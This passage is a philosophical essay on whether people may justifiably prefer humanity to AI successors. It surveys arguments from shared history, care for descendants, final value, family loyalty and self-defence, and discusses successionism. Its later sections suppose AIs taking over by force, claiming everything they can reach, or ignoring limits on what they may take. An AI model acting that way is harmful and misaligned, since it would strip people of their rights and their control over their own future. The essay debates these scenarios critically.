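Savulescu also asks us to imagine discovering that half of all human beings are made of silicon instead of carbon. Hardly anyone would mind much, so he concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species doesn't matter. The everyday idea of humanity, which grew out of the ways people respond to one another, would include both halves.

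If that is right, our descendants could still be human in the everyday sense even if biologists classified them as a new species. Williams's defence would weaken only as their way of life became harder for us to recognize, and it would give us little reason to be loyal to descendants who knew neither friendship nor grief. His defence also doesn't exclude every possible AI, as the example of the silicon neighbours shows. An artificial being that had grown up among people and shared their lives might be one of us, but the paperclip machine plainly would not.

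### A history in common

Savulescu later helped look for a better basis for this loyalty. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) compare two fires. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly alien with all the mental abilities of a person. They think you should save the alien. In the second, the human has those abilities too, and it seems permissible to save the human. They suggest this is because only humans share the biological and cultural history in which our species developed the abilities that set it apart from other animals.

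They think reasons of this kind are weak, because what we owe to any person, human or not, comes first. But even a weak reason can decide between two futures that are equally good from an impartial point of view.

People born 25,000 generations from now will have our whole history behind them, however much their bodies and values have changed, although it will be only a small part of theirs. Today's AI systems have learned about that history from records but took no part in most of it. If humans and AIs lived and worked together for the next thousand years, however, they would have a long history in common. An appeal to shared history therefore gives people more reason to prefer humans to newly built AIs than to AIs that have been companions for centuries.

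### Depending on people who are not yet born

In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen notes that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time, even if humanity never goes extinct. The difference between this and extinction seems to be that other people will survive them, and Mogensen asks why that is so important.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world where everyone becomes infertile, as in *Children of Men*. Scheffler thinks many people would lose heart. It would seem pointless to begin research on a cure for cancer that might take fifty years, and even writing a novel or studying history might lose much of its appeal. If so, much of what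 we value now depends on people we will never meet.

This is a conjecture about how people would react, and some would surely go on playing music or looking after their friends. It also differs from Williams's argument. Pugh and colleagues report that Scheffler doubts whether partiality towards humanity as a whole makes sense. His argument requires only that people care about projects that their successors will have to continue or enjoy.

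Almost none of the projects people are pursuing today depend on anyone being alive in 700,000 years. A cancer researcher needs patients within a few decades, and a novelist may hope for readers in two hundred years. Scheffler's argument therefore supports concern for our near successors much more than for remote ones. Remote descendants will have their own projects, which will depend on whoever comes after them. Handfield expects such projects to eventually conflict with impartial reasons, which he thinks will come to favour letting the species die out.

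Whether AIs could replace human successors depends on what a person is working on. A mathematician might be delighted for AIs to finish her work. But successors that can't get cancer would not console a cancer researcher, and a man restoring his village church wants people to sing in it. An AI civilization could give some people's work a future if it continued human science and literature, but not if it had no interest in either.

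### Keeping something valuable

Johann Frick, in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that more happy lives would make the world better, but happy AIs could provide those too. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable as an end and not only for the welfare it contains. On this view, wanting humanity to survive is like wanting a great work of art or a natural wonder to survive.

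The second reason appeals to people who think that creating a happy person is in itself neither better nor worse than not creating one. They can't object to extinction on the ground that it would prevent happy people from existing. The philosopher John Broome argues that this neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real harms. For example, suppose a plan would hurt everyone alive but also create a billion happy AIs. If creating the AIs is neither better nor worse, the whole plan may come out as neither better nor worse, which seems wrong.

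The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a related attitude, a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist even when we could replace them with something better. Pugh and colleagues illustrate it by imagining that we could build a finer pyramid only by demolishing the Great Pyramid of Giza and building on its site. Many people would keep the Great Pyramid, though they could still welcome a finer one elsewhere. Similarly, they could welcome a splendid AI civilization alongside humanity without wanting it to replace humanity. Cohen admitted that a large enough improvement might justify the replacement, but thought we should still regret the loss.

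Cohen's principle would equally protect an established AI civilization from people who wanted to replace it with humans, so the principle isn't a bias towards one species, but critics suspect that it is just a dislike of change.

The principle raises a problem about our own descendants. Cohen didn't want genetic engineers to remove all of humanity's bad features, perhaps including envy, because he thought our faults were part of a package worth keeping. On his view, it would be a loss if our descendants changed beyond recognition, even if no AI was involved. Frick's position is less clear because, as Finneron-Burns notes, he ends by asking what the survival of humanity means without giving a positive answer.

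Whether preferring humanity is a prejudice might depend on whether humanity is more like a painting or a language. Every alteration damages a painting, and a perfect copy doesn't make up for burning the original. If humanity is like that, even AIs that had learned everything from us could not replace it. A language can survive enormous changes, as English has since Chaucer, and it can pass to speakers unrelated to its earlier ones. Anyone who uses the language comparison to count our remote descendants as part of humanity has to accept that some AIs might carry on human life too.

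### Preferring one's family

Some opponents of successionism concede that they can't justify a theory of value that counts only biological humans. They say they prefer their own kind, much as they prefer their own families. Few parents would let someone kill or sterilize their children to make room for kinder and cleverer ones.

One such opponent imagines chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas gradually become intelligent and morally good, then peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Even if the llamas ran the world well, the chimpanzees would have a complaint against them that they would not have if their own descendants evolved into something else.

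Another person answered that being inborn doesn't justify a preference, since he has an inborn urge to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to resist it. He is right, but we resist that urge because acting on it harms other people. Loving one's own children more than other children usually doesn't harm the others, and it becomes wrong when a parent harms other children to benefit their own.

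People's direct love for their descendants fades quickly over the generations. Relatedness, as measured in Hamilton's rule, halves with each generation, so it is only 1/1,024 after ten. Most people will never know the names of descendants that distant. But a woman who wants her daughter to be happy usually wants her daughter's children to be safe too, and the daughter will want the same for her own grandchildren. Concern can therefore pass along a very long line without anyone having to love a stranger half a million years away. This doesn't guarantee that the people at the end of the line will be good, because small changes can still add up, as they can when each generation endorses the next.

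Family feeling doesn't exclude all AIs either. People love adopted children, and one successionist imagines people who come to know a wise and compassionate AI and would rather it carried on after them than any child they might have. Someone more cautious wanted to meet any proposed successor first, to find out whether it would bring the kind of joy that comes from watching a child play and learn. If people did come to love an AI, they would have a reason to make it *their* heir, but they still couldn't give it what other people's children stand to inherit.

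### A right to defend one's own line

A blunter defence is that people don't have to justify their existence. They may protect themselves, have children and keep some power over their lives, even if other beings would make better use of their atoms.

In one parable, a man walking in a forest meets a stranger who offers to replace the forest with plastic plants. The stranger promises him more of whatever he says he likes about it, such as the greenness or the birds. The man can't list everything he values there, and he would be foolish to give up the forest because his list was incomplete.

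A critic replied that people have already logged most American forests several times, and that it is easy to imagine a better forest, with enormous trees that are easy to climb, peaches and walnuts to eat, and no mosquitoes. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we should never improve a forest. But the critic's forest is better for the people who walk in it, and an AI takeover might leave no people to enjoy it.

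The right of self-defence doesn't depend on having particular traits, so our remote descendants will have it however much they change. They can use it against whoever threatens them, but it gives us no special reason to want them to exist. It also permits people to resist any AI that takes over by force, even one that learned everything it knows from us, but it gives no grounds for objecting to an AI that people freely choose as their successor.

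### Racism and the AIs' own loyalties

A racist might also claim that he is only being loyal to his own kind. Pugh and colleagues discuss this problem with an example in which one person is drowning on one side of a pier and two strangers are drowning on the other. You may be justified in saving the one person if he is your brother, but not if he is a stranger you choose because he is of your race. Sharing a group with someone is therefore not enough to justify favouring them.

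One suggestion is that a loyalty is acceptable if people need it to flourish, which would justify friendship but not racism. But if racism somehow did help people flourish, it would be acceptable by this test too, so Pugh and colleagues look for a firmer basis, such as relationships that are valuable in themselves. They appeal to shared history as such a basis, though they admit this needs more defence.

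Williams thought that racists usually justify their preference differently from people who favor humanity. Racists tend to offer excuses, such as invented differences in intelligence, whereas people openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason and add nothing to it. Savulescu answered that racists don't have to offer excuses, since one could just say "because he's white." Such a racist would be no better for leaving out the excuses, so this difference can't be what makes loyalty to humanity acceptable.

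Asking what people do with their loyalty is more useful. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander asks whether Native Americans who didn't want English colonists to wipe them out were racist, and says that would be a really strange way to use the word. He defends their resistance, and ours to an AI takeover, by appealing to rights to life, liberty and property. People can use those rights to defend their own group without believing it is superior, but not to justify taking another group's land. Loyalty to humanity likewise would not justify tormenting an AI that can suffer.

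If every group may favour itself, however, AIs may do so too. One critic asked why AIs shouldn't claim everything they can reach, and why the founders of AI companies shouldn't ignore every objection and defend their businesses. If loyalty had no limits, the strongest group would win, and that might well be the AIs. Under Alexander's limits, AIs could prefer one another as friends and partners, but they could not take what belongs to humans. Humans would have to accept the same restriction, so reserving every planet for themselves would be hard to defend once AIs had interests of their own.

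A powerful AI might ignore these limits, and people could lose most of their influence through trade and law without anyone violating their rights. Both are reasons to think about the matter before building such AIs, when deciding not to build them would still take nothing from anyone.

### People who feel no attachment

Some people don't share this loyalty. One said he felt no more attachment to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs living then, because he expected neither to share his values. Most of the defences above can't show that he is mistaken, since they describe what people may care about, not what they must. They do show that other people aren't prejudiced merely because they care about more than he does.

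His indifference to the year 12,000 also has little bearing on a takeover that might happen while he is alive, and it doesn't give him authority to accept the risk for everyone else. Such views would be a practical problem if they were common among people who build AI. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that a large fraction of them lean towards a utilitarianism that aims to maximize total well-being, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Someone can hold that moral theory without being willing to impose the risk on others, but even a few people who were willing could do a great deal of harm.

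In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain why successionism spreads. Besides the discomfort of building something dangerous, he points to ideas that people already admire. Many Westerners grew up with civil-rights activists as heroes, so a warning against "speciesism" can make defending humanity feel like bigotry. Disgust at human cruelty may make our replacement seem fair, and thinking of AIs as our children may make it seem natural.

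Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but in this analysis he deliberately doesn't argue about whether it is true. One reader objected that somebody could write a similar essay about the fear of AI, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of ideas of AI doom. He does argue against successionism in an appendix. One of his objections is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace them would mainly have to use force or trickery.
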